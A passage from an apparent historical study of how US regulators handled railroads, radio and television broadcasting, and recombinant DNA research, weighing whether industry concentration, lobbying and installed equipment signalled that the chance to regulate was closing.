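The test is better evidence about legislators than about railroad presidents, and a general voting record may reflect economic interests. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a law written mainly for the railroads. Some railroads did gain from the 1887 law, however, so it is only a moderately good test of whether Congress could overcome the industry's resistance. The 1906 law is a better one. By then, as Merrill (2011) recounts in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model*, the railroads wanted Congress to legalise pools and create a special court to review the commission's orders,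 but the law did neither.

### How the Supreme Court weakened the commission

The 1887 Act did not let the commission enforce its own orders. If a railroad ignored one, the commission had to ask a federal court for an injunction. The Act made the commission's findings "prima facie evidence", which stood unless rebutted, and judges took this as permission to hear new evidence and decide the facts again. A railroad that lost before the commission could therefore start again in court, and the average case took four years.

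In May 1897 the Supreme Court held in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, better known as the Maximum Freight Rate case, that the commission could declare an existing rate unreasonable but could not set a maximum for the future. A railroad that lost could replace an illegal rate with one slightly lower, and the shipper would have to complain again. Later that year, in the *Alabama Midland* case, the Court confirmed that judges could take new evidence. It also held that competition at the more distant city could make conditions there different enough to excuse a higher short-haul rate. Competition was the usual reason for the difference in rates, so the ruling left section 4 with little effect. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that it went far to make the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

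The Interstate Commerce Commission lost nearly every important rate case that reached the Supreme Court by 1905, but its exact record is uncertain. Histories often say that the railroads won fifteen of sixteen cases. Landry and Stone, in *The Trans-Missouri Case*, find a single victory for the commission in roughly its first decade, but the case they name was a government suit under the Sherman Antitrust Act and did not involve a commission order. An encyclopedia entry, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, credits the commission with one successful appeal between 1897 and 1906. The commission had also won a case in 1894 over its power to compel testimony, so fifteen out of sixteen can only be a count of rate disputes. Merrill notes that some of those defeats sent the question back to the commission instead of settling it for the railroad.

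### Repair, 1903–1910

Large shippers extracted secret discounts, called rebates, from railroads. The Elkins Act of 1903 punished both the railroads that gave rebates and the shippers that took them. Many railroads welcomed the law because rebates cost them revenue, so its passage is weak evidence that Congress could defeat the railroads. The law also did not restore the commission's power over rates, and Constitutional Law Reporter attributes the demand for stronger regulation partly to the act's failure to end abuses.

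President Theodore Roosevelt campaigned for a stronger law, and the commission drafted the bill that Congressman William Hepburn introduced in January 1906. According to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the House passed it by 346 votes to 7, and the Senate passed it in May by 71 to 3. The House accepted the final version in June by 214 to 4.

The Hepburn Act allowed the commission to set a maximum rate after holding a hearing and finding the existing rate unlawful. The commission no longer had to sue to put its orders into effect. They took effect after at least thirty days unless a court suspended them, and each violation carried a $5,000 penalty. Railroads had previously benefited from delay because they could keep charging the old rate while the commission sued. Now they had to persuade a judge quickly to suspend the order. The Act also required standard bookkeeping, which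 Britain's railways had lacked in 1867.

The votes were lopsided, but senators had argued for months over how far courts could second-guess the commission. Supporters of "narrow" review wanted judges to intervene only when a rate was so low that it amounted to confiscation, while supporters of "broad" review wanted them to keep retrying the facts. The Senate rejected every amendment that would have settled the matter and passed a bill that did not mention it. Kolko dismissed the debate as unimportant. Merrill argues that it was important because orders that took effect automatically would matter much less if judges could easily suspend them and retry the facts.

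The Supreme Court settled the question in the commission's favour. In 1907 it began leaving the commission to decide whether rates were reasonable. In 1910 it held that judges could ask whether an order was constitutional and within the commission's authority, but not whether it was wise. Two years later it said that courts should accept findings supported by "substantial evidence". Merrill interprets this as a strategic retreat by justices who feared that Congress would curb their powers. The timing fits, though he admits it is still somewhat unclear where the Court found its new standard.

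The Mann–Elkins Act of 1910 let the commission suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated, and required the railroad to prove that the increase was reasonable. It also revived the short-haul rule. The railroads got the specialised Commerce Court they had wanted, which overturned the commission so often that shippers were outraged. The Supreme Court reversed four of the first five Commerce Court decisions it reviewed, and Congress abolished the court in 1913.

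Effective regulation may still have done harm. The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the Interstate Commerce Commission, once it had the power to control rates, held them too low and deprived the railroads of investment.

### Moving rails and replacing couplers

Railroads can change their prices without rebuilding anything, so two other episodes are better evidence about physical lock-in. In the 1880s most southern track had a gauge of 5 feet, while nearly all the rest of the country used 4 feet 8½ inches or a gauge close enough for the same trains to use. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, southern railroads narrowed 13,000 miles of track. *The Days They Changed the Gauge* describes how crews had hammered in the inside spikes well beforehand, so they only had to move one rail three inches and fix it in place. The railroads also altered the wheels of thousands of rail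 cars.

Nobody forced the companies to convert. They already belonged to a cartel, and Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, argues that this may be why they could agree to do it. A railroad that converted alone would have cut itself off from its southern neighbours. By converting together, the companies took a large share of freight from coastal steamships. Total shipments and prices on the routes Gross studied did not change, which suggests that the cartel kept much of the benefit. The episode shows that a very large installed base can be changed with about two days of work when its owners expect to profit, but not that a government could have ordered the change as cheaply.

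The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 is evidence about compelling companies to change equipment already in use. Brakemen still stepped between moving cars to join them by hand, and worked many brakes from the car roofs. The U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* required automatic couplers and power brakes. It banned unequipped locomotives and cars from interstate traffic, so companies had to refit old stock as well as buy better new stock. The country had about a million freight cars.

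The technology was familiar by then. The Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* reports that 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars had Westinghouse's automatic air brake by 1880. An association of car builders had also been working to standardise couplers and brakes, so Congress could require equipment that worked across railroads. Railroad unions strongly supported safety laws, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993).

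Congress gave the companies until January 1898 to refit their cars, and the commission then extended the deadline to August 1900. People certainly died because of the delay, but refitting a million cars would have taken years under any law, so the long wait is weaker evidence of the industry's overwhelming power than Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) suggests. The companies paid for the work, and the requirement stayed in force.

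### Rising signals and stronger rules

By 1874, when the country had 72,000 miles of railroad, infrastructure lock-in and organised resistance to the Granger laws were both visible. Track gauge was largely standardised by 1886. Concentration grew later and is harder to measure. By 1893, 33 companies, each with at least $100 million of capital, together operated about 69 per cent of the mileage. In 1906, seven groups accounted for two-thirds of it, but each group controlled many companies, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

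If those seven groups had been equal in size, each would have held about 9.5 per cent of the national mileage. Together they would have added about 635 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, far below the 1,800 that now counts as highly concentrated, although a national figure does not show local monopolies. Regulation probably also encouraged mergers, because buying one another's shares became more attractive once the law forbade separate companies to fix rates together.

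| Law | Miles of railroad | Reach | Delay | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granger laws, 1871–74 | 72,000 (1874) | Existing railroads | A few years | Upheld in 1877; three states soon retreated; no power over interstate rates after 1886 |
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | 149,000 | All interstate railroads | 13 years from the first House votes | Rate control largely gone by 1897 |
| Safety Appliance Act, 1893 | 176,000 | Old and new equipment in interstate use | Seven years from passage to full force | Held |
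| Elkins Act, 1903 | 208,000 | All interstate railroads and their shippers | Little resistance | Held, but abuses continued |
| Hepburn Act, 1906 | 224,000 | All interstate railroads | Nine years from the 1897 rulings | Held |
| Mann–Elkins Act, 1910 | 240,000 | All interstate railroads | Four years from the Hepburn Act | Held, except for the Commerce Court |

None of these laws compensated the owners, although the courts required that rates leave them a fair return on their property. Congress regulated railroads more successfully in 1906 than in 1887 by the measures of reach, price and survival, even though the network and the largest railroad groups had kept growing. In this case, concentration and infrastructure lock-in were both false alarms that the window for regulation was closing.

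Sunk investment may even have helped the regulators, since a railroad that disliked its regulated rates could not move its track to another country. The railroads' customers were also unusually well organised. Many were businesses with large freight bills, rather than the scattered public that loses to a few firms in Mancur Olson's account of lobbying. In 1910 a witness for the Chicago Association of Commerce and the National Industrial Traffic League, a shippers' group, welcomed the Supreme Court's new deference to the commission in testimony to senators.

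Regulation was hardest between 1897 and 1906, and the immediate cause was the wording of the 1887 Act. Congress had not clearly given the commission power to set future rates or made its orders binding. Tracking mileage, mergers, technical standards and lobbying in 1887 would not have revealed either defect. Congress could correct both with an ordinary statute.

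## American broadcasting, 1920–1962: licences, networks and sets in use

Britain's early railway Acts gave companies rights that later Parliaments hesitated to revise. Congress took the opposite approach to radio, giving stations short licences and no ownership of their frequencies. Unlike in railways, the public bought most of the equipment, so a new technical rule could make receivers in voters' homes useless.

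### How federal control lapsed in 1926

Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other over a much greater distance than either can serve, often producing a steady whistle. In a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1934), Senator Clarence Dill of Washington, who had helped write the radio law, said listeners could count on a 100-watt station for only about 5 miles, but regulators tried to keep 100-watt stations on the same frequency about 100 miles apart. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles (now called kilohertz). Divided into 10-kilocycle channels, it held 96, and the United States left six of them to Canada.

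Regular broadcasting began in 1920 under a 1912 law Congress had written mainly for ships and radiotelegraphy. Stations needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that the secretary had to license anyone who met the law's requirements. Herbert Hoover, then secretary, continued to assign frequencies and hours with the industry's cooperation. In 1925 his department stopped issuing new licences, which made the existing ones valuable. Commercial owners such as the Chicago Tribune could afford to buy stations, but the Chicago Federation of Labor could not.

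The Zenith Radio Corporation then challenged Hoover's authority. According to the case summary in Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, Zenith's licence allowed it to broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station was silent. Zenith admitted broadcasting at other times. The charges listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) included a transmission from Mount Prospect, Illinois, to Seattle in December 1925. The judge ruled for Zenith in April 1926. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the court found that the secretary had no authority to add conditions that Congress had not written into the law, and the Attorney General's office soon agreed.

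Almost 200 new stations opened between July 1926 and February 1927, and older ones changed frequency or raised their power as they liked. The Supreme Court later wrote that private firms' control of frequencies before 1927 had led to chaos. An article on a Clemson University economics blog disputes this on the grounds that the Commerce Department had enforced first-come rights. If that is correct, the disorder lasted months rather than years and came from the loss of a working rule.

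Meanwhile, state courts had begun to make their own rule. In November 1926 an Illinois judge protected the Tribune's station from a newcomer because it had used the frequency first. If other courts had followed, frequencies might have become private property, and the government might have had to pay owners before moving them. On 8 December Congress passed a resolution that limited the length of licences and made stations waive any claim to their frequencies.

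### The Radio Act of 1927

The full statute, the *United States Radio Act of 1927* (U.S. Congress, 1927), followed in February. It provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof". No broadcasting licence could last more than three years, and every applicant had to sign the waiver. The Act created a Federal Radio Commission, which was to grant licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The commission could change a station's frequency, power or hours on the same grounds, even against its owner's wishes. It could also make special rules for "chain broadcasting" (networks), and had to refuse a licence to any firm that a federal court had found guilty of monopolising radio.

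The Radio Act of 1927 required stations to waive any claim to a frequency against the government's power to regulate it. Congress managed to reserve this power when 6.75 million American homes already had a receiver and hundreds of stations were on the air. The stations accepted the waiver partly because they needed somebody to stop the interference. James Morrison had wanted to reserve a similar power over British railways in 1836.

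### The reallocation of 1928

The Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928) counts 698 stations in July 1927, nearly eight for each of the 90 available channels, although some stations shared time. In March 1928 Congress ordered the commission to give each of the country's five zones equal facilities. This was awkward because the western zone had almost fourteen times the area of the north-eastern one but fewer than half as many people.

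The commission first told 164 stations to show that they deserved to continue. It closed 26 of them, another 32 lost their licences by default, and four surrendered theirs. Of the rest, 81 received no penalty. Two Chicago stations whose power the commission had cut from 500 watts to 100 challenged the Radio Act in court, and the judge upheld the Act.

In August the commission issued General Order 40, which rearranged the whole band. It set aside 40 channels, eight in each zone, for high-powered stations that would reach rural listeners. Another 35 were for regional stations of up to 1,000 watts, and the remaining 15 were for local and shared uses. The new assignments took effect on 11 November. At a hearing in April, the National Association of Broadcasters and two other trade groups had recommended changing existing assignments as little as the law allowed. Louis Caldwell, a lawyer who spoke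 for several stations at that hearing, became the commission's general counsel two months later.

The commission favoured stations with good equipment, popular programmes and an established record. It denied preferring networks, and noted that many stations joined one only after receiving a good assignment. For example, in June 1928 it raised the power of a station in Superior, Wisconsin, from 250 to 1,000 watts so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his summer home. The station soon joined a large network. Even without favouritism, these criteria suited owners who had money to spend.

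### The networks grow and the colleges leave

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company, founded the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) in 1926 with General Electric and Westinghouse. NBC soon ran two networks, the Red and the Blue. The Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) followed in 1927. When the commission created 24 clear-channel stations, whose frequencies were free of interference at night, 21 of them went to network affiliates.

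In September 1928 the commission ordered stations less than 300 miles apart not to use clear channels for the same network programmes, except for one hour each evening. It postponed the order within a month. The official reason, given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Radio Service Bulletin* (1928), was to gain practical experience first, while the commission's own report refers to "the storm of protest from the listening public". Listeners liked the network programmes, and the commission put no serious limit on the networks until 1941.

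Colleges had run many of the earliest stations. The historian Robert McChesney counts 95 college stations in 1927 and fewer than half as many by 1930. Senator Henry Hatfield of West Virginia later complained that educational stations mostly had to broadcast in the daytime, when few adults could listen, and that one pioneer had found itself on a channel with 51 others. But Dill reported that by the start of 1932 the commission had received 81 applications from educational institutions for additional or better facilities, and had granted 32 in full and 27 in part and refused only ten. Money was also short, and North Dakota's educational station closed because it could not pay its running costs. The commission's assignments probably made such failures more likely, but they were not the only cause.

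### The Wagner–Hatfield amendment

In 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to replace the Radio Commission with a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that would also regulate telephones and telegraphs. Robert Wagner of New York and Hatfield proposed an amendment that would cancel every broadcasting licence, redistribute the frequencies, and reserve a quarter of all facilities for educational, religious, farm, labour and other non-profit stations. Wagner said that commercial stations held 98 per cent of facilities. Hatfield said that educational institutions alone held 9.61 of the 444 units in which the commission measured facilities, or 2.2 per cent. Dill objected that these figures left out the educational programmes on commercial stations, but Hatfield had already told the Senate that most of those aired in hours the stations had failed to sell.

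The proposal, which would have cancelled existing licences, came from the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order that had repeatedly asked for more airtime for its New York station. Hatfield credited the proposal's progress to the National Education Association. William Borah of Idaho sympathised but asked whether Congress could void licences it had authorised. Wagner answered that no licence then ran for more than six months, and he changed the cancellation date from 90 days to six months to address Borah's concern. The short licences settled the question in the Senate within a few minutes, whereas the British Parliament had spent much of 1844 on a similar question about railway companies.

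The Supreme Court had already confirmed the government's position in 1933, when it upheld the commission's transfer of a frequency from two Chicago stations to one in Gary, Indiana. The Court ruled that broadcasters had made their investments subject to regulation, in an opinion reprinted in the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports*.

The amendment also drew objections over how it would fund stations. A high-powered station cost $100,000 to $200,000 to build and about as much to run each year, so Wagner and Hatfield would have let non-profit stations sell enough time to support themselves. Dill said that listeners would then hear the same advertising under different owners. He also pointed out that a conference of educators in Washington a week earlier had asked only for further study. Wallace White of Maine warned that the plan would go through American radio "like a tornado".

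The amendment failed on 15 May by 23 votes to 42, and would have passed if ten senators had switched sides. Simeon Fess of Ohio had once proposed reserving 15 per cent of time for education, and complained in the debate that advertising polluted the air. He leaned towards the amendment until he heard that the stations could sell time, and then voted against it.

Congress told the FCC to study reserving channels instead of reserving them itself. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) records that hearings opened that October, and in January 1935 the FCC advised against reserving fixed percentages.

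Broadcasters had lobbied throughout. In *NAB Reports* (1934), their association attacked a proposal to cut the maximum licence term from three years to one, and the final Act kept three. Hatfield also put into the record a Chicago Tribune article about CBS's friends in Washington. Henry Bellows, a CBS vice-president who chaired the association's legislative committee, was a former radio commissioner and a friend of Roosevelt from Harvard. Another former commissioner, Sam Pickard, had gone straight to CBS in 1929. The Tribune owned a competing station, so its article should be read with caution, but the commission's 1928 report confirms that both men had been commissioners.

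### Whether the contest ended in 1927 or 1934

McChesney's *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993) describes the years from 1928 to 1935 as a contest over whether American radio would be mainly commercial. In this account, the reformers had considerable public support but faced a better organised industry, and politicians stopped treating commercial control as an open question after the 1934 Act.

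The economist Thomas Hazlett dates the broadcasters' victory to 1927. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises the argument that Hoover wanted discretion over who could broadcast, and the owners of major stations wanted protection from new competitors. On this account, the Radio Act gave both what they wanted and ended the property rights that the courts had begun to recognise. One piece of evidence is that the new commission quickly refused to make room for more stations by widening the broadcasting band. The commission said the neighbouring frequencies were already too crowded.

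Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, also points out that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 Act in 1934, after seven years of watching it work. That counts against the economist Ronald Coase's view that Congress had rejected private property in frequencies by mistake. It is weaker evidence that Congress had set out to protect existing broadcasters, because a legislature that postpones a subject will also re-enact the old law. White told the Senate that he would have preferred to create the new commission, transfer the old powers to it and leave broader legislation until the following year.

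The two accounts are about different things, so both may be largely right. After 1927 it was harder for newcomers to get a frequency, and after 1934 it was harder to take frequencies away from commercial use. Neither law protected every existing station; the commission closed dozens of small ones in 1928.

Reformers later got the educational channels they wanted on frequencies that nobody had occupied. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934* dates the first of these channels to the arrival of FM radio in 1941. In 1952 the FCC reserved 242 television channels for education. New technology therefore reopened a window that seems to have closed for the original band.

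### Breaking up NBC

At the end of 1938 network affiliates used more than 97 per cent of the country's night-time broadcasting power, and NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85 per cent of it, according to FCC figures that the Supreme Court later quoted. If the two had split 85 per cent equally, they would have contributed about 3,600 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (2 × 42.5²), twice the level that now counts as highly concentrated, and an unequal split would have contributed more. The industry looked far less concentrated when measured by number of stations, because only about half of the 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network.

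The FCC opened an inquiry in 1938 and issued its network rules in May 1941. NBC and CBS contracts had bound stations for up to five years and stopped them from carrying a rival network's programmes. The new rules banned this exclusivity, shortened contract terms and strengthened a station's right to reject programmes. They also barred the FCC from licensing a station affiliated with a company that ran more than one network, a rule aimed at NBC.

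NBC and CBS sued, arguing that the FCC could regulate interference but not business arrangements. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to two. The justices relied on the commission's public-interest powers and its authority over chain broadcasting, which Congress had granted in 1927 and kept in the 1934 Act. That year, RCA sold the Blue network to Edward Noble for $8 million, at no expense to the government. The network became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC).

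Two signals that the window was closing, a concentrated industry and a strong lobby, were false alarms in this case. The FCC still changed existing contracts and forced the largest firm to sell a network. But its rules did not stop a few networks from later dominating television, and it did not try to revive non-profit radio on the old band.

### Moving FM radio

FM, which the engineer Edwin Armstrong had developed, gave much clearer sound than AM radio. Broadcasting (1940), a trade magazine, reported that the FCC had given 35 channels between 43 and 50 megacycles to commercial FM. It also reported that many AM broadcasters privately feared the competition, although most were expected to apply for FM licences. Commercial service began in January 1941, but the war soon stopped the production of sets.

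In June 1945 the FCC decided to move FM to a higher band, which became today's 88 to 108 megahertz. About 400,000 existing sets could not receive it. The FCC's engineers had predicted that signals reflected from the upper atmosphere would cause interference on the old band when sunspots peaked. Armstrong disputed the forecast, and the engineer behind it later acknowledged mistakes. RCA supported the move, which freed frequencies for television, its main interest after the war.

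The FCC let stations use both bands until January 1949 but paid nothing to them or to listeners. Manufacturers had to design new sets and stations had to buy new transmitters. FM grew for a few years and then stagnated until the late 1950s. It is hard to say how much of the stagnation the move caused, because television was also taking audiences and advertising, and many FM stations only repeated AM programmes.

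### Reversing the colour television decision

Television posed the same problem on a much larger scale. In 1941 the FCC adopted a black-and-white standard drafted by the National Television System Committee, a group of industry engineers. After the war CBS wanted approval for a colour system. It transmitted red, green and blue images in rapid succession, and a spinning disc in the receiver coloured them. The system scanned the picture at a different rate from the 1941 standard, so existing sets needed an adapter to show the programmes even in black and white. RCA was developing a colour system that existing sets could receive without an adapter, but in 1950 its colours were poor.

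The FCC understood that delay would make the choice harder. In September 1950 it offered to postpone its decision if manufacturers would build new sets that could handle both scanning rates. That would have stopped the number of incompatible sets from growing while engineers improved the alternatives. Most manufacturers refused, and in October the FCC approved the CBS system.

RCA sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the FCC in May 1951. CBS began commercial colour broadcasts in June, to almost no audience. In October the government asked CBS to stop making colour sets, to save materials for the Korean War. CBS agreed and ended its colour broadcasts too. It had built only about 200 sets. When the government lifted its restrictions in March 1953, CBS said it would not resume. In December the FCC approved a compatible system, which the industry committee had developed largely from RCA's work.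 The system added colour information to an ordinary black-and-white signal, so older sets could still show the broadcasts in black and white.

| Start of year | American homes with television | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0.9 million | Colour hearings open in September |
| 1950 | 3.9 million | FCC approves the CBS system in October |
| 1951 | 10.3 million | CBS starts colour broadcasts in June and stops in October |
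| 1952 | 15.3 million | Colour production still restricted |
| 1953 | 20.4 million | FCC approves the compatible system in December |
| 1954 | 26.0 million | |

The simplest explanation for the failure of CBS colour is that by 1953 too many homes had sets that could not receive it. RCA's resistance also mattered. Its lawsuit took seven months while sales of black-and-white sets boomed, and most of the other manufacturers CBS needed sided with RCA. The wartime halt made matters worse because it did not apply to black-and-white sets. These causes are hard to separate from the number of incompatible sets, since each gave that number more time to grow.

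Demand for colour was also weak. The first compatible sets cost about $1,000, and in 1962 only around 1 per cent of homes with television had colour. CBS might therefore have failed in 1951 even without the war. The number of incompatible sets better explains why nobody revived the CBS system two years later.

In 1945 there was about one FM set for every 80 homes with a radio, and most of their owners could still listen to AM. By January 1951 nearly a quarter of all American homes had a television. That difference is probably much of the reason the FM decision lasted and the CBS decision did not. But RCA supported the FM move and opposed CBS colour, so these two cases alone cannot show whether the regulator was responding to the number of sets or to the largest manufacturer.

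### The UHF tuner law of 1962

In 1952 the FCC opened 70 new television channels at ultra-high frequencies (UHF), above the twelve VHF channels already in use. Most existing sets could not receive the new channels. Few people paid extra for a UHF tuner when there was little to watch on UHF, and advertisers avoided stations that few people could receive. W. Brian Arthur later modelled this kind of path dependence. By 1961 well under a tenth of new sets had a UHF tuner, and many UHF stations had closed.

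The FCC considered making several cities all-UHF, which would have forced existing VHF stations to move. Those stations and their supporters in Congress objected. Under a compromise, the FCC suspended the plan and Congress passed the All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962, which let the FCC require every new set to receive all the channels. The requirement applied to sets made from the end of April 1964. Manufacturers had complained that the tuners would add $20 to $30 to the price of a set.

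The law exempted sets already in use, in roughly 49 million homes, and relied on their owners to replace them eventually. By 1970 more than two-thirds of homes with television could receive UHF. The 1844 railway Act had also exempted existing railways, but television sets wore out much faster than railways, so exempting existing sets did far less damage to the policy.

### Dating the signals and measuring the difficulty

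Lobbying appeared first. The National Association of Broadcasters was founded in 1923, and by 1928 it was asking the commission to leave existing stations mostly as they were. Concentration followed with the founding of NBC in 1926 and CBS in 1927, and by 1938 night-time power was extremely concentrated. The main technical standards for AM radio were in place by 1928 and those for black-and-white television by 1941. The installed base of radios was also large by 1928, at nearly 12 million sets by the commission's estimate. Television sets became numerous only in 1949 and 1950.

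| Decision | Reach | Delay | Price | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act, 1927 | All stations | Ten months from the Zenith ruling | No compensation | Held; re-enacted in 1934 |
| Reallocation, 1928 | Existing stations; 62 closed | Under eight months from the March law | No compensation | Held |
| Wagner–Hatfield amendment, 1934 | Would have covered all stations | Never passed | Licences would have ended without payment | Defeated |
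| Network rules, 1941 | Existing networks and contracts | Five years from inquiry to final ruling | No public money; NBC sold a network | Held |
| FM move, 1945 | Existing stations and sets | About nine months from the hearings | About 400,000 sets | Held |
| CBS colour, 1950 | Colour programmes; existing sets needed adapters | 13 months from the hearings to approval, then seven in court | Adapters, or lost programmes, for millions of homes | Held in court, failed in practice |
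| Compatible colour, 1953 | New colour sets; old sets still worked | Three years from the CBS decision | Nothing for existing owners | Held |
| UHF tuner law, 1962 | New sets only | Ten years from the opening of UHF | $20 to $30 a set | Held |

The signals were worst at predicting what government could do to broadcasting companies. Lobbying and concentration may have shown seven or eight years ahead that reserving AM channels would be hard by 1934, but both were even stronger when the FCC broke up NBC. The number of radios in use does little to explain the Wagner–Hatfield vote, because the amendment would have redistributed frequencies within the same band and every listener could have kept the same set.

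The number of sets was a better guide when a rule would have made them obsolete, but even then it left little time to act. Fewer than a million homes had television at the start of 1949, and more than ten million had it two years later. The FCC took 13 months from the opening of its colour hearings to its decision, which was quick for a contested technical rule but too slow for a market growing that fast.

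## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1990: guidelines without an American statute

A rule on recombinant DNA in the 1970s would have made little existing equipment useless, whereas a new television standard could do so in millions of homes. Biologists did the work with bacteria on ordinary laboratory benches, and hardly any companies used the technique. The White House, the main research agency and the responsible subcommittees all said they wanted the same safety standards to apply to everyone, but Congress never passed a law.

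### The technique and the fears

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that recognises a short sequence and cuts wherever that sequence occurs. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, isolated in 1972, leaves ends that stick to any other DNA it has cut. The biologist can therefore join a toad's gene to a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides, and may also make the protein that the gene encodes.

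The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Scientists also worried that bacteria might acquire genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. Nobody knew how likely any of this was. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quotes a speaker citing the official guidelines' admission that the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on".

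### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

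About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the participants, about 90 of whom were American. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The meeting did not formally discuss the letter. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up in charge of the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

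The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and resume work with safeguards that depended on the estimated risk. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to resume without such detailed restrictions. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts later complained that the scientists were making public policy and "were making it in private", as *Germ Line Gene Editing* reports.

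### Whom the guidelines bound

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which meant careful ordinary practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind built for the most dangerous germs. They also set levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, no more than one cell in 100 million could perpetuate the foreign DNA in the wild. Scientists could make up for less of one kind of containment with more of the other. Cloning random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory with weakened bacteria, or a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria that had also passed tests in animals. The guidelines banned some experiments, including the release of recombinant organisms outdoors.

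The guidelines at first bound only scientists with NIH funding. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, explains that other federal agencies then applied them to the research they funded, while most companies complied voluntarily. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants. Naumann (1986), in *Federal Regulation of Recombinant DNA Technology*, notes that the NIH never stated its legal authority for enforcing them. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, still lost grants after trying recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without permission. The NIH could not use this penalty against a company that paid for its own research.

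### The Cambridge moratorium

On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) should do this research in the city at all. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium that summer and later extended it by four months. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how a citizens' board met twice a week through the autumn while scientists explained and argued over their plans.

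The board recommended allowing research that followed the NIH guidelines, with additions such as a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council agreed in February 1977. Its ordinance applied to everyone in the city, so it could bind companies as well as universities. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other places also worked out local rules.

Many Harvard scientists resented the delay. Chira writes in *Red Tape and DNA* that workers in one laboratory there said a Californian group had made a discovery they could have pursued themselves. The ordinance did not keep the industry away in the long run, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

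### The Kennedy and Rogers bills

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that a new law was needed to cover research outside the NIH's authority. Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists, to set safety standards and license laboratories. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports the Senate committee's estimate that the commission and its 50 inspectors would cost about $3.6 million in the first year. Violators could have lost their licences and been fined up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. In the House, Paul Rogers of Florida introduced *H. R. 7897* (1977), which would have given the job to the existing Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

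The campaign against Kennedy's bill came mainly from scientists. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University and former president of the American Society for Microbiology, helped assemble a coalition of more than two dozen scientific groups. They called the commission needless bureaucracy and objected to giving non-biologists a majority on it. They did not oppose all legislation on recombinant DNA; Halvorson told Fields that the House bill met most of their principles.

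Some universities lobbied for federal legislation, as long as it overrode local rules in cities such as Cambridge. Harvard hired a registered lobbyist, helped found a group called Friends of DNA and drafted its own bill. Chira's *Playing to Win* quotes a congressional aide who called the House bill of 1978 "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Environmental groups and Kennedy wanted to preserve local rules.

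### New evidence in the summer of 1977

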